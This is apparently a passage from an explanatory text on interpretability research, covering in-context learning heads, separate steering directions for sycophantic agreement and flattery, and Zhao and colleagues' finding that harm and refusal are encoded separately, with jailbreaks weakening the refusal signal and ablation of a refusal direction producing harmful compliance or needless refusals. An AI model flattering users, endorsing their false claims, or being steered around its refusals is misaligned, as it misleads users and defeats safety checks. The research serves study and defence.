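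This is a good reason to split in-context learning into using repeated text and inferring a task from examples. If the two are separate, ablating function-vector heads should harm finding opposites more than continuing a repeated passage. If they were a single ability, there would be no reason to expect a difference. The split is also a reason not to substitute a score on one for a score on the other. Psychologists might have made the same distinction without looking inside the model, since continuing a passage and inferring a rule are plainly different tasks. The work on heads showed that the distinction matters to the explanation, and that explaining falling loss does not automatically explain how models learn from examples.

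If many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, the two abilities may share an origin, even though a trained model can lose one and largely keep the other. A researcher who studies how abilities develop might therefore want to keep them as one phenomenon.

### Agreement, praise and refusal

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, whether by agreeing with their false claims or by praising them lavishly. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) compared these two behaviors with genuine agreement, in which the user is right, to test the natural assumption that both kinds of sycophancy come from one tendency to please.

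For each behavior, they averaged a model's activations on examples that showed it, averaged them on examples that did not, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction **d**. Adding a multiple of **d** to the activations should strengthen the behavior, and subtracting it should weaken the behavior. If **d**₁ and **d**₂ have length 1, adding α**d**₁ changes the amount of **d**₂ in the activations by

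α(**d**₁ · **d**₂).

The change is zero if the directions are perpendicular and half of α if they are 60 degrees apart. Later layers could still mix the behaviors, so researchers have to check the model's answers as well as the angles. Vennemeyer and colleagues did so in several models and could raise or lower each of the three behaviors with little effect on the other two.

Under the old category, stopping a model from flattering people should also make it less likely to endorse their mistakes. Under the new division, it may still endorse them, and suppressing false agreement need not make it argue with users who are right. The steering experiments support both predictions of the new division, but training changes a model in more ways than adding a vector does. The examples might also have differed in wording, since praise has its own vocabulary, so the separation would be more convincing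 if it held for flattery without the usual compliments.

Refusal is a better test because here the division explains failures that people already cared about. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in 13 chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models represent harm separately from this direction. Activations at the end of the user's request mainly encoded whether the request was harmful, and those at the end of the markers that follow it encoded whether the model would refuse.

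Steering along the first direction led models to classify harmless requests as harmful. Steering along the second tended to make them refuse without changing whether they classified a request as harmful. The question of why a model refuses therefore splits into how it classifies requests as harmful and what makes it refuse.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations indicate harm | Ordinary refusal | Some jailbreaks |
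| Activations indicate no harm | Needless refusal | Ordinary answer |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the model's signal for refusal but left its signal for harm in place. If refusing and registering harm were the same thing, a jailbreak could succeed only by disguising the harm. The finding implies that a detector that reads the harm signal should catch requests that the model goes on to answer. They built one, and across different jailbreak methods it did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. It also continued to work after further training had made the models comply with harmful requests. Separating refusal from registering harm thus led to a successful prediction about prompts that had previously been classed only as failures to refuse.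 The harm signal may not survive every attack, particularly from people who know about the detector.

### One mechanism for two tasks

Looking inside a model can also give researchers a reason to group phenomena they had listed separately. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) compares the indirect-object task with a colored-objects task, in which a model reads a list such as a blue pen, a red cup and a green book, and has to give the color of one item. A psychologist might classify the indirect-object task as understanding who did what and the colored-objects task as remembering properties. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 percent of their attention heads.

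That figure alone would not justify lumping the tasks together, because circuits can share many connections and still be unable to perform each other's tasks. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction still had a median similarity of 0.45. For circuits of equal size, that means they shared about 62 percent of their connections.

Merullo and colleagues had better evidence that the two tasks use the same process. In the indirect-object task, some of GPT-2 medium's middle-layer heads turn later heads away from the wrong name. This step was not working properly in the color task, where the model gave the right answer only 49.6 percent of the time. If the process is shared, supplying the missing step should improve the model's answers. When the researchers made four of the middle heads behave as they would in the indirect-object circuit,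 accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. The later heads also changed as expected from that circuit.

The model's behavior is therefore better described as "choose one of several earlier words by excluding the others" than by either task's name. This description accounts for most of the model's errors with colors, and the researchers used it to work out how to correct them, which they could not have done by treating the tasks separately. The description comes from one small model released in 2019, and a newer model might do the two tasks in unrelated ways. Even within the indirect-object task, Rai and colleagues found variants that seem to need different circuits, so a type that joins two tasks may cover only some of the prompts in each.
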